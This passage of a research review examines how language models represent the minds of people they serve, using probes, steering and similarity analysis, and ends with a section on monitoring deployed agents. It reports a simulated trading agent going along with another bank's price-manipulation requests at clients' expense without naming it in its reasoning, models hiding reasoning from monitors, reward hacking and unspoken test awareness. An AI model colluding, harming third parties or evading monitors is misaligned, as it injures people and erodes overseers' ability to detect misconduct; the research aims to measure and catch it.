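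All ten mental directions aligned with the partner probe more than either control did (p < 0.001 in every case). The biological control is the stronger test because its prompts also contrast a human with an AI. If the partner probe had captured only that distinction, the biological direction should have aligned just as well. Attention, social cognition and cognitive processing aligned most strongly. Emotions and experience, which would be more useful to know about for a late payment, also aligned more than the controls, but less than those three.

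Three further controls covered the style of an interaction, and their results are harder to interpret:

| Control | Differs from biology? | Differs from shapes? |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | Yes (p < 0.001) | No (p = 0.52) |
| Expertise | No (p = 0.59) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Helpfulness | Yes (p < 0.001) | No (p = 0.81) |

These p-values are consistent with expertise aligning with the partner probe about as much as biology does, and formality and helpfulness about as little as shapes do. Metzgar concludes that the probe's direction is specific to minds. But some of the style prompts compare "someone" with "someone", so they lack the contrast between human and AI that every mental prompt contains. That difference alone should produce low alignment. Prompts about a formal human and an informal AI, and the reverse, would make a better test.

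### Safety and the minds of robots

Kim and colleagues built three concept directions in both the base Llama 3 8B and the version trained to follow instructions, to see what the training had changed. The safety direction ran from complying with 260 harmful requests to refusing them. The mind-attribution direction ran from denying that things such as robots, cheetahs and oceans have minds to affirming that they do. The theory-of-mind direction ran from wrong to right answers about what characters in a story think or want.

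| Compared with the safety direction | Angle before training | Angle after | Average change in cosine, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributing mind to non-humans | 97° | 122° | −0.167 |
| Theory of mind | 85° | 77° | +0.001 |
| Physical properties of the same non-humans | – | – | +0.036 |

Two directions at 90° are unrelated, so an angle of 122° means that the direction for attributing mind had become partly opposed to the direction for safety. The control in the last row did not change significantly, which suggests that the shift concerned minds rather than robots or cheetahs as topics.

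The angles make the shift look larger than it typically was because they come from the last layer, layer 32. The cosine for attributing mind fell by about 0.41 there, more than twice the average drop across all layers. Kim and colleagues avoided the last fifth of the layers when they chose a safety direction for their other experiments, because directions there tend to be noisy. Their significance tests also treat the 32 layers as independent observations, although each layer builds on the one before. The decrease is credible, but the evidence for it comes from one small model.

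None of the questions used to build the mind-attribution direction were about humans. Extending the method to people is difficult because "I don't think this courier can feel worry" is false, while the same sentence about a toaster is true. A direction built from such pairs might separate false statements from true ones and have little to do with minds. Statements about matters of degree, such as how long a courier would brood over a small slight, avoid this problem because either version could be true.

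### Emotions that belong to someone in the text

In Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, starting from the 50th token (a word or part of a word), and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This gave one direction, or vector, per emotion.

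The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol for pain. Raising the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, while changing almost nothing else, makes the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers.

That is impressive, but it also shows a difficulty, because the user isn't terrified. The activation reflects how dangerous the situation is, or perhaps the reply Claude is about to write. If "nervous" became more active when an agent processed a courier's invoice, the activation could similarly reflect the situation of a company running out of cash.

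Another test comes closer to what the courier's case requires. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people felt different emotions, followed by a sentence that mentioned both people again. When the text returned to one person, the representation of that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the representation of the other person's emotion stayed low. Claude had linked each emotion to the person who felt it and retrieved it when that person reappeared.

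They also compared vectors for the speaker's emotions with vectors for the other party's emotions in a dialogue. The two sets were nearly at right angles. Neither set was specific to the human or the AI assistant, since replacing the speakers with "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced much the same vectors. This suggests that the representation of another party's emotions doesn't depend on the model being in its assistant role, which is encouraging for the courier's case, although the courier is neither the speaker nor the listener in a dialogue.

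So these directions probably can track emotions that a model ascribes to a human in the text, at least at the moments when the text mentions that human. A test could give a payment agent two payees, a courier who is nervous about rent and a supplier who is calm, and swap the two in half the runs. Researchers would then measure the "nervous" vector each time the discussion returned to either payee:

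ascribed nervousness = activation at "the courier" − activation at "the supplier"

Comparing this difference between the assistant and agent prompts would cancel out any nervousness that belongs to the company's finances.

A smaller difference under the agent prompt wouldn't necessarily mean that the agent ascribed less worry to the courier. The vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the upcoming text, and an agent about to write an invoice total has little need to represent the courier's worry. This is the narrowed-attention explanation applied to the model's activations. To test it, researchers could copy the conversation at that point, ask how the courier feels about waiting, and read the activations as the model begins to answer. If the difference between the two prompts disappears, the agent still ascribed the worry but didn't use it in the task.

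Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for an emotion signal that stays active throughout a conversation, whatever the topic. They trained a probe on dialogues in which speakers expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. The probe identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of test cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model may instead store a character's emotions in the earlier text and retrieve them when needed. If so, a monitor may have no continuous signal of the courier's distress to track.

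The main published criticism is of a different claim, that Claude has "functional emotions". Sofroniew and colleagues use this term to mean that these representations influence Claude's behaviour somewhat as emotions influence people. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) reply that human emotions reorganize attention, speed up decisions and shift motivation, while nothing comparable happens in Claude. They add that brain studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each emotion, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of what fear means than like fear.

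The criticism is persuasive about Claude's own emotions, but it matters little here, because judging whether a courier is afraid requires a concept of fear but not the feeling. The vectors measure whether an emotion is present, not how much the model thinks a person is able to feel. A courier who happens to be calm would score low on "afraid" even if the model attributed a rich inner life to couriers.

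### Distances between minds

Representational similarity analysis compares patterns of distances and doesn't look for a particular direction. In Metzgar's version, the model receives the prompt "Think about" followed by one of the 13 characters from the 2007 survey. The analysis has three steps:

1. Calculate the distance between the activations for every pair of characters, as 1 minus their cosine similarity. Thirteen characters make 78 pairs.
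2. Calculate the distance between the same pairs in the human ratings, with experience and agency as the two coordinates.
3. Rank both lists of distances and correlate the ranks.

With four characters, there are only six pairs. The human distances below follow from the survey's scores, and the model's distances are invented.

| Pair | Distance in human ratings | Distance in the model (invented) |
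|---|---|---|
| Baby, dog | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Dog, robot | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Baby, robot | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Woman, dog | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Woman, baby | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Woman, robot | 1.06 | 0.60 |

The rank correlation is 0.26. Most of the mismatch comes from the woman and the baby, who are far apart in the human ratings because babies can't plan. The invented model puts them closest together, perhaps because both are human. Activations contain everything a model represents about a character, including species, age and the kind of text it appears in, so a low correlation doesn't mean the model lacks a human-like picture of minds.

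Metzgar concludes that the geometry of mind perception in language models partially reflects the human one. The match was also weak when the base model answered the survey's questions. When the model's map of the characters was rotated and rescaled to fit the human map as closely as possible, the mismatch was 0.70 on a scale from 0 (a perfect fit) to 1 (no fit). Another measure of overall similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.41. Both results were better than chance (p = 0.03 and 0.02), but they are based on only 13 characters.

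Any such correlation should be judged against how closely people agree with each other. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) split its participants into two random groups and used the agreement between the groups as the upper bound for a model. If two such groups correlated at only 0.6, a model that reached 0.5 would be close to the upper bound.

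For agent framing, the comparison between the two prompts matters more than the comparison with people. The distance between the courier and a delivery van should shrink if the agent prompt made couriers seem more like machines, and the distance between the courier and a dog should shrink if it made them seem more like animals. A van is a better reference than scheduling software, which the model might start to represent as a fellow agent.

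Unlike the other two methods, this one would still work if a new role rotated all the activations together. A probe would fail, but the distances would stay the same. Something similar happens with Claude's emotion vectors. The vectors for the speaker and for the other party point in nearly unrelated directions, yet the pattern of similarities among the 171 emotions is almost the same in both sets.

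### Directions that move during a conversation

Suppose a probe trained on ordinary chats detects less feeling attributed to the courier when the model acts as an agent. The model may be attributing less mind to the courier, or it may represent the courier's feelings just as strongly but along a direction that the probe wasn't trained to detect.

If the direction turned by 60°, for example, the probe would pick up only half the signal, because the cosine of 60° is 0.5. If the model represented a courier's capacity for worry with a strength of 8 in both roles, the courier would score 8 in the chat and 4 in the budget meeting.

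Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that this is a serious possibility. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to simple questions, and summarized its performance by a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

A positive margin means that true answers score higher than false ones. They then replayed conversations in which a chatbot came to claim that it was conscious, or described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. For questions about those topics, the margin became negative, meaning that the probe now scored false answers higher than true ones. Margins for general science questions barely changed.

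Lampinen and colleagues had tried to prevent this by including a training prompt that told the model it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers, so the probe had to find a direction that held through at least one change of behaviour. The margin still swung back and forth in a scripted argument between two copies of a model, as the model took each side. Science fiction stories with similar content had much less effect, which suggests that playing a role matters more than reading about one. The changes were also larger in the 27-billion-parameter model than in smaller versions, so using bigger models may not help.

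Gemma's own answers to the chakra questions also went from 78% correct to 0% over the same conversation, so the probe wasn't simply broken. It may have tracked what the current character would say, which matched the truth only while the character was an honest assistant. Similarly, a probe for attributed mind might measure what a budget agent would say about couriers. That would be worth knowing, but it would describe a role rather than a fixed view held by the model.

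Probes can also fail under a more ordinary change of setting, from single questions to conversations. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes to detect when a single question lacks the information needed to answer it, then applied them to conversations in which users revealed the information bit by bit. In the middle and later layers of three of the four models, the chance that a probe ranked an incomplete conversation above a complete one was between 20% and 55%, when guessing would give 50%. The direction in the activations that separates incomplete from complete inputs differed by 57 to 81 degrees between the two settings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google's engineers met the same problem in practice, with probes performing poorly on long contexts and conversations of many turns.

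Retraining the probe on conversations brought the figure back to about 93%. But a classifier based only on which words the users had typed did just as well, so the new probe had no demonstrated advantage over reading the text.

Some directions also appear to still work when a model changes role. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B in its default role to predict which of two tasks it would choose. They then prompted the model to play other characters. The most extreme was an evil persona, whose preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. The probe's predictions correlated positively with the evil persona's choices, at 0.24, whereas a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have produced a negative correlation.

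That is weak for practical use, and probes trained on the persona itself did better. Still, the personas seem to partly share a representation of their preferences. It is unknown whether they also share a representation of how much other people can feel. Agent framing is a milder change than an instruction to be evil, so there is some reason to hope that a probe would transfer to it.

### Measuring how far the role has moved

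It would help to know how different the model's role as an agent is from its role as an assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, offer a measure. They prompted three open models to play 275 characters, from consultants and teachers to ghosts and pirates, and had each character answer the same 240 questions. They averaged the activations for each character and then calculated:

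Assistant Axis = average for the default assistant − average over all characters

A reply's position on this axis shows how close the model is to its usual role. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or editing and drifted away when users talked about emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position.

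In the courier example, these findings suggest that the help assistant could end up farther from the default role than the budget agent, although "agent framing" sounds like the bigger change. The budget agent ranks invoices, which is a bounded practical task, and analysts, evaluators and consultants all lie near the assistant end of the axis. The help assistant answers a courier who is desperate about rent, which is closer to the emotional conversations that caused drift.

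A model's role could change without changing its position on the axis, because roles differ along many dimensions and the axis measures only one. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the next most important dimension appeared to run from collective characters, such as a swarm or a hive, to individual ones, such as a teenager or a comedian. Telling a model "You are one of four agents" might move it along that dimension while its position on the main axis remains that of an ordinary analyst, so researchers should measure both.

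The two dimensions help researchers decide how far to trust a probe, though neither measures attributed mind. If two prompts with the same task produce similar positions but different probe scores, a change of role is a less likely explanation for the difference, though still possible. If the positions differ a lot, the probe needs more checking before anyone interprets its score.

### Checking that a loss is real

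The most important precaution is to train the probe on both settings, with half the examples from help desks and half from teams of agents. Each half should have equal numbers of couriers who are easily hurt and couriers who aren't. Otherwise the probe can learn to detect features of the setting, such as a budget meeting, instead of whether the model represents the courier as easily hurt. The labels should come from explicit descriptions in the text, such as a statement that a courier brooded for a week after a customer's rude remark.

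Since Lampinen and colleagues' probe failed despite training on two kinds of prompt, researchers also have to test a probe on settings it has never seen, such as a team that schedules shifts. Held-out sentences from the same template are too easy a test. The emotion probe did well on Claude's dialogues but poorly on ordinary documents, which shows that good results in one setting may not carry over to another.

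Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, suggest a further remedy. They had a model play honest and deceptive characters, found the three main dimensions along which the characters' activations differed, and trained probes to detect deception from those three coordinates alone. These probes usually generalized better to new datasets than probes trained on the full activations, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. With only three coordinates, a probe is less able to learn irrelevant details. The models were small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and nobody appears to have tried the method on attributed mind. To do so, researchers could have a model play bosses, nurses and landlords who differ in how much feeling they see in others.

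Explicitly described couriers can also serve as reference points under each prompt. In this invented example, the probe comes from ordinary chats, and the agent's scores fall for two different reasons:

| Probe score (invented data) | Assistant | Agent, direction has turned | Agent, less feeling attributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A courier whom slights hurt badly | 8.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| A courier who shrugs slights off | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
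| The courier with the unpaid invoice | 6.8 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Position between the reference couriers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The position is the unpaid courier's score minus the lower reference score, divided by the gap between the two reference scores. When the direction turns, all three scores halve, so the position stays at 0.80. When the agent attributes less feeling to the unpaid courier, only the courier's score falls, and the position drops to 0.40.

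An agent might also discount everyone's feelings, including those the text states outright. The gap between the reference couriers would then shrink, as it also does when the direction changes. A new probe trained only on agent conversations can help distinguish these explanations. If it separates the two couriers as clearly as the old probe does in chats, the agent still represents the difference, but along a different direction. If even the new probe separates them poorly, the agent probably represents the difference more weakly.

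Neutral concepts, such as the length of a shift or the size of a van, show whether a prompt disturbs probes in general, but they deserve less trust than they usually get. In the chakra conversation, readings for general science questions stayed stable while those for questions about chakras reversed, so readings for worry could change even if those for shift length stay steady. The reference couriers are a better control because they concern the same capacity in the same kind of person.

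Finally, a probe should outperform a classifier given only the text. In a comparison of this kind by Gilg and colleagues, the probe rated harmless tasks above harmful ones when the model played the assistant and reversed that order when it played the evil persona. A classifier built on another model's representation of the same text rated harmless tasks higher in both roles. If a text-only classifier finds the same drop in the feeling attributed to humans as the probe does, the difference may lie in the wording of the budget meeting, and the activations add nothing that a reader couldn't find in the transcript.

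## Testing causes by intervention, and monitoring deployed agents

Even a probe that outperforms a reader of the transcript shows only that a model's activations contain some information. The model may not use it. In one example from *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), people share something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and want either recognition or criticism. Both versions of the message end the same way, and only an earlier clause reveals what the person wants. A probe on the small model Qwen2.5-3B told the two apart with 100% accuracy, even for phrasings that weren't in the probe's training data. But when people wanted only recognition, the model offered unrequested feedback in 35% of its replies.

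A budget agent could fail the courier in the same way, by representing the courier's worry in its activations without that affecting the payment. To find out whether attributing a feeling to the courier affects the payment, researchers have to change that attribution inside the model and check whether the payment changes.

### How steering works

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while the model is running:

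h′ = h + a × d

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, d is the direction, scaled to length 1, and a is the strength. If a layer had only two activations, 2 and 1, a push of strength 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) would change both to 5. A negative strength pushes the other way. The prompt stays the same, so any consistent change in the output comes from the push.

The layer where a probe works best can be a poor place to steer. In Kwon's experiment, the probe was already perfect at layer 24, but steering there barely changed the replies. Steering at layer 30 raised the share of replies without unrequested feedback from 65% to 98%. To check that this wasn't a lucky choice, Kwon also picked the layer and steering strength using half of the objects and tested them on the other half. The improvement held in both models tested this way.

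A push has to be strong enough to have an effect, but not so strong that it damages the text. Comparing two directions at equal strength can still be unfair, because one may disturb the model more than the other. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) therefore compares directions at strengths that produce equal side effects, measured by how much each push changes the model's predictions on unrelated sentences.

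Steering with random directions of the same length shows how much any change of that size affects the replies. Kwon tried 48 random directions on each of two models, and none changed the replies as much as the learned direction, although the best came close. In a further experiment, where people wanted either to be heard about a difficulty or to have it solved, steering also appeared to work, but random directions had just as much effect.

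Attributed feeling also needs a sentiment control. Texts about easily hurt people are probably sadder or more sympathetic than other texts, so a direction built from them may partly represent tone. Researchers can build a separate sentiment direction, s, also of length 1, and subtract the overlap:

d′ = d − (d · s) × s

The result is at right angles to s. If it still raises the courier's bonus after rescaling, but s alone doesn't, tone is an unlikely explanation.

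### Steering Llama towards a human partner

Metzgar used steering to test whether the partner-label direction affects how Llama-2-13B-Chat writes. The model answered 60 questions, such as how to ask a neighbour to be quieter, without steering, steered towards "human" and steered towards "AI". Metzgar steered the model at the 15 layers with the most accurate probes. To check that the text stayed coherent, Metzgar divided the number of distinct words by the total number of words, which gives repetitive text a low score.

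The two pushes differed significantly on 13 of 21 language measures, when chance alone would produce about one. Pushing towards "human" led to more questions, mental-state language and fillers. Sentiment and politeness did not change, although the label in the prompt had affected both, so the direction doesn't simply make the model more pleasant.

The count of 13 may be somewhat too high, because Metzgar appears to have chosen the strength partly by how many measures it changed. Metzgar also compared only the two pushes and the unsteered model, without random directions, so some of the extra fillers might come from disrupting the model in any direction. One reply steered towards "human" passes the repetition check but is full of stage directions such as "giggle" and "blush", and it reads like a caricature of casual speech.

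The test is good evidence that the direction influences Llama's style. It doesn't show that the model attributed more feeling to its partner, because the direction combines everything that distinguishes human partners from AI ones. Llama also had nothing to divide in this test, so a chattier reply isn't evidence that it would pay anyone sooner.

### Good detectors can be poor levers

Metzgar steered with the probe's own weights, which may not be the most effective choice. Sadeghi and Becker built a range of directions, from one that works like a probe to the simple difference between two averages. They tested these directions on truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between averages than the best direction for detection was. When side effects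 were equal, the best direction for detecting truthfulness had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference between averages. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective.

A probe can become more accurate by correcting for something irrelevant. If worried couriers in the training examples write messages of very different lengths, a probe for worry may partly subtract the model's representation of message length. But shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction would then also change how the model represents length.

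Kwon found the opposite pattern, in which the difference between averages failed and the probe's direction worked. However, Kwon also changed the layer and did not test whether the direction or the layer made the difference. There is no safe rule yet for choosing a direction, so researchers should try both kinds and choose using separate data.

Kwon's successful push also had an unwanted effect. In one model, it cut the share of replies that gave any feedback from 77% to 7% when people had explicitly asked for blunt criticism. A push meant to raise the courier's bonus could likewise make the agent generous to everyone.

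Steering may change a model's decisions more easily when there is no clear answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards admitting that they didn't know an answer. This turned 18 to 44 percentage points more of the models' uncertain errors into admissions, but only 2 to 5 points more of their confident errors. Steering in random directions also affected uncertain errors more than confident ones. Dividing a bonus between two people with equal needs is probably more like the uncertain cases, so an experiment that steers this decision needs random directions as a control.

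### A silver trader and its clients

*A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) tested steering over a much longer task. Gemma 3 12B played Deutsche Bank's silver trader in a simulation based on a court case about price manipulation. According to the prompt, AI agents also ran the other banks' desks, so Gemma was always an agent among agents. Each episode contained 46 chats, dated from 2007 to 2013, and five days of trading.

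In each episode, the other bank, UBS, asked six times for help moving the price of silver. Deutsche Bank's clients had stop-loss orders, which trigger a trade automatically when the price reaches a set level, so pushing the price that far could cost them money. Margolin kept the requests the same and varied only the sentences around them. The loss version added "If it stays up here, we're both underwater", and the blame version also made the agent responsible for fixing the problem. The gain and credit versions did the same with profits. Each wording had ten episodes.

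| UBS's wording | Requests the agent went along with | Clients' simulated losses |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | $0.76 million |
| Gain | 10% | $1.21 million |
| Credit | 18% | $1.27 million |
| Loss | 25% | $1.77 million |
| Blame | 33% | $2.81 million |

"Went along" means that the agent traded in the direction UBS wanted, which doesn't prove that it meant to collude. The effect may also be specific to Gemma. A second model, Ministral 3 14B, went along with 27% of neutral requests, and no other wording changed that rate significantly.

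The clients appeared only as "Client A" and "Client B". Their losses more than tripled from the neutral version to the blame version, although nothing about the clients had changed. Another agent's wording can therefore lead to worse treatment of third parties without any evident change in how the model represents them. Margolin didn't measure attributed mind or include an assistant condition, so the experiment can't show whether the clients' feelings ever affected how the model treated them. But the result does mean that a test of agent framing has to keep the other agents' messages constant.

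Steering the agent by adding the direction associated with loss wording made it 6.4 percentage points less likely to go along than steering with random directions did, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. Margolin had predicted that adding it would make the agent more likely to go along. Most of the influence of the wording came from the earlier conversation. With neutral wording throughout, the estimated probability of going along was 18%. Changing the wording of only the latest request raised it to between 25% and 30%, while changing only the earlier conversation raised it to about 41%.

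Margolin also built directions from documents full of emotional phrases about loss, gain, blame or credit. With one of these directions active for a single request, the agent sold through a client's stop-loss order in 37 of 40 replies, compared with 1 of 10 without steering and 0 of 10 with steering in a random direction. When the loss or blame direction stayed active for whole episodes, the agent refused all 60 requests in words. It read its growing record of refusals before each new decision. The effect of steering at one moment may therefore poorly predict the effect of the same steering over a whole discussion.

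Very strong pushes damaged the agent's reasoning. At eight times its natural strength, the credit direction left the replies readable, but 93% of the agent's reasoning mentioned no price, position, stop-loss order or client. A check for readable text would miss this, so researchers running a budget experiment should also check that the agent still refers to the right people and amounts.

### Restoring the courier's feelings, then removing them

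The most informative test in the courier example would reverse the suspected change inside the model. In the earlier invented examples, the courier's bonus fell from €52 under the assistant prompt to €43 under the agent prompt, and the score for attributed feeling fell from 6.8 to 4.4. Suppose this score measures position along a well-tested direction, d.

Researchers would run the agent again and add the missing amount wherever the text mentions the courier:

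h′ = h + (6.8 − 4.4) × d

This raises the courier's score by 2.4, because d has a length of 1. They would then check whether the bonus returns to €52. In the reverse test, they would subtract 2.4 from the courier's score under the assistant prompt and check whether the bonus falls to €43.

Researchers have to base the size of the push on the measured gap in the courier's score. If they kept pushing until the bonus reached €52, almost any direction that increased generosity would pass the test. If the courier's score didn't fall under the agent prompt, there would be no gap to close, and the lower bonus would need another explanation.

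| Agent, feeling restored | Assistant, feeling lowered | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to €52 | Falls to €43 | Lower attributed feeling explains the loss |
| Rises to €46 | Falls to €49 | It explains about a third of the loss, and something else, such as a spending target, explains the rest |
| Rises to €52 | Stays at €52 | Lower attributed feeling reduces the bonus only in the agent role, perhaps because a norm protects people in the assistant role |
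| Stays at €43 | Falls to €43 | Attributed feeling affects the assistant's choice, but something else keeps the agent's bonus low |
| Stays at €43 | Stays at €52 | Attributed feeling doesn't explain the loss, or the push didn't work |

These readings hold only if pushing along random directions or the sentiment direction doesn't have the same effect as pushing along the tested direction. Another useful control is to apply the push at mentions of the AI recipient. If that also raised the courier's bonus, the direction would probably be changing the agent's general mood rather than its view of the courier.

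The last row is ambiguous, because a direction from a perfect probe can still have no effect, as Kwon found at layer 24. Researchers therefore need to show that the push changes something that clearly depends on the courier's feelings, such as how upset the courier is when the model continues a story. The probe can't confirm this by itself. When Margolin pushed the trading agent towards holding its position, the readout stopped flagging any risk, but under the loss and blame directions the agent still sold in at least 94% of replies.

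Asking for a rating first can change both the choice and the activations. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tracked probes for states such as wellbeing and interest in eight models. Asking a model to rate its own state moved the probe's score by about three standard deviations, and so did asking how long its last reply was. Asking for ratings of a courier may have a different effect, but a question could easily disturb the state that the experiment is trying to restore.

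Researchers should apply the push both at the moment of decision and throughout the team's discussion, since the trading agent responded so differently in the two cases. They also need access to the model's activations, which only the developer has for most leading models. No published study appears to have run either half of this test.

### What monitors could catch

A company that already uses agents to pay people needs to notice unfair treatment even before anyone knows its cause. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

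The simplest approach is to read the model's written reasoning. This would catch an agent that writes "couriers rarely complain, so they can wait", but not one that reaches the same decision without writing down why. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, finds that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than the institute expected.

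*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the same trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Margolin's much smaller agent also revealed little. It never named the misconduct in its reasoning in the 55 cases where it went along with UBS. Its chat messages expressed agreement in 7% of the cases where it went along and 10% of those where it didn't.

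Probes read a model's internal activations rather than its written output, and they take little enough compute to run continuously. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. A similar probe could check the courier's score each time the courier is mentioned. But it would detect only the property it was trained to detect, and it could fail if the direction for that property changed during a long conversation.

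The advantage of reading activations over using simpler information may also be modest. Margolin's readout of the trading agent's activations ranked a request the agent went along with above one it didn't in 93% of comparisons. The wording, the date and the agent's earlier behaviour alone reached 90%. Among requests on the same date, the gap was wider, with 83% for the activations and 74% for the simpler information.

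Translating activations into text can reveal things that nobody thought to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description, with greater reward for closer reconstructions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. A description of a payment agent's activations might reveal that the agent had mistaken a courier's account for a shell company's.

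But the training directly rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions. A description could include an invented detail, or omit the courier's worry because it contributes little to the activation. Another tool for reading concepts from activations has similar problems. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it partly by filtering out spurious words. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on translation tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

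| Method | Could catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | A stated reason for making the courier wait | A reason that the model doesn't write down |
| Probe | A fall in attributed feeling at any mention of the courier | Anything it wasn't trained to detect, or a direction that has moved |
| Translation into text | An unexpected view of the courier | Weakly represented feelings, or the truth behind a plausible invention |

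Conflicting results from the methods can also be useful. If the probe shows that the agent attributes less feeling to people, but its written reasoning looks considerate, a person should check the payment. None of the three methods appears to have been tested on how much mind an agent attributes to people.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose that a company's agents make 10,000 payment decisions a month, and that in 100 of them an agent treats someone worse because it attributes too little feeling to them. A probe flags 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. (These numbers are invented too.)

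| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other decisions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are real, even though the probe sounds accurate. At ten minutes per alarm, someone would spend almost 100 hours a month checking them and might stop taking them seriously.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the probe would also miss more real cases. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5% and the detection rate to 60%, the probe would raise about 50 false alarms and 60 real ones, and it would miss 40 cases instead of 10. Asking a second monitor to confirm each alarm involves the same trade-off, and it helps less if both monitors make mistakes on the same decisions.

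Flagging individual decisions may be the wrong approach to a small, widespread bias. If agents pay couriers half a day later than AI suppliers on average, no single payment will look suspicious. But the company could compare 2,000 payments to people with 2,000 equally urgent payments to AI suppliers. If delays typically vary by five days, the standard error of the difference is about 0.16 days:

5 × √(1/2,000 + 1/2,000) ≈ 0.16

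A half-day gap would then be about three times the standard error, and hard to dismiss as chance. The comparison would show that couriers are waiting longer, but not whether the agents attribute less feeling to them. The company could correct the longer wait without first settling the cause.
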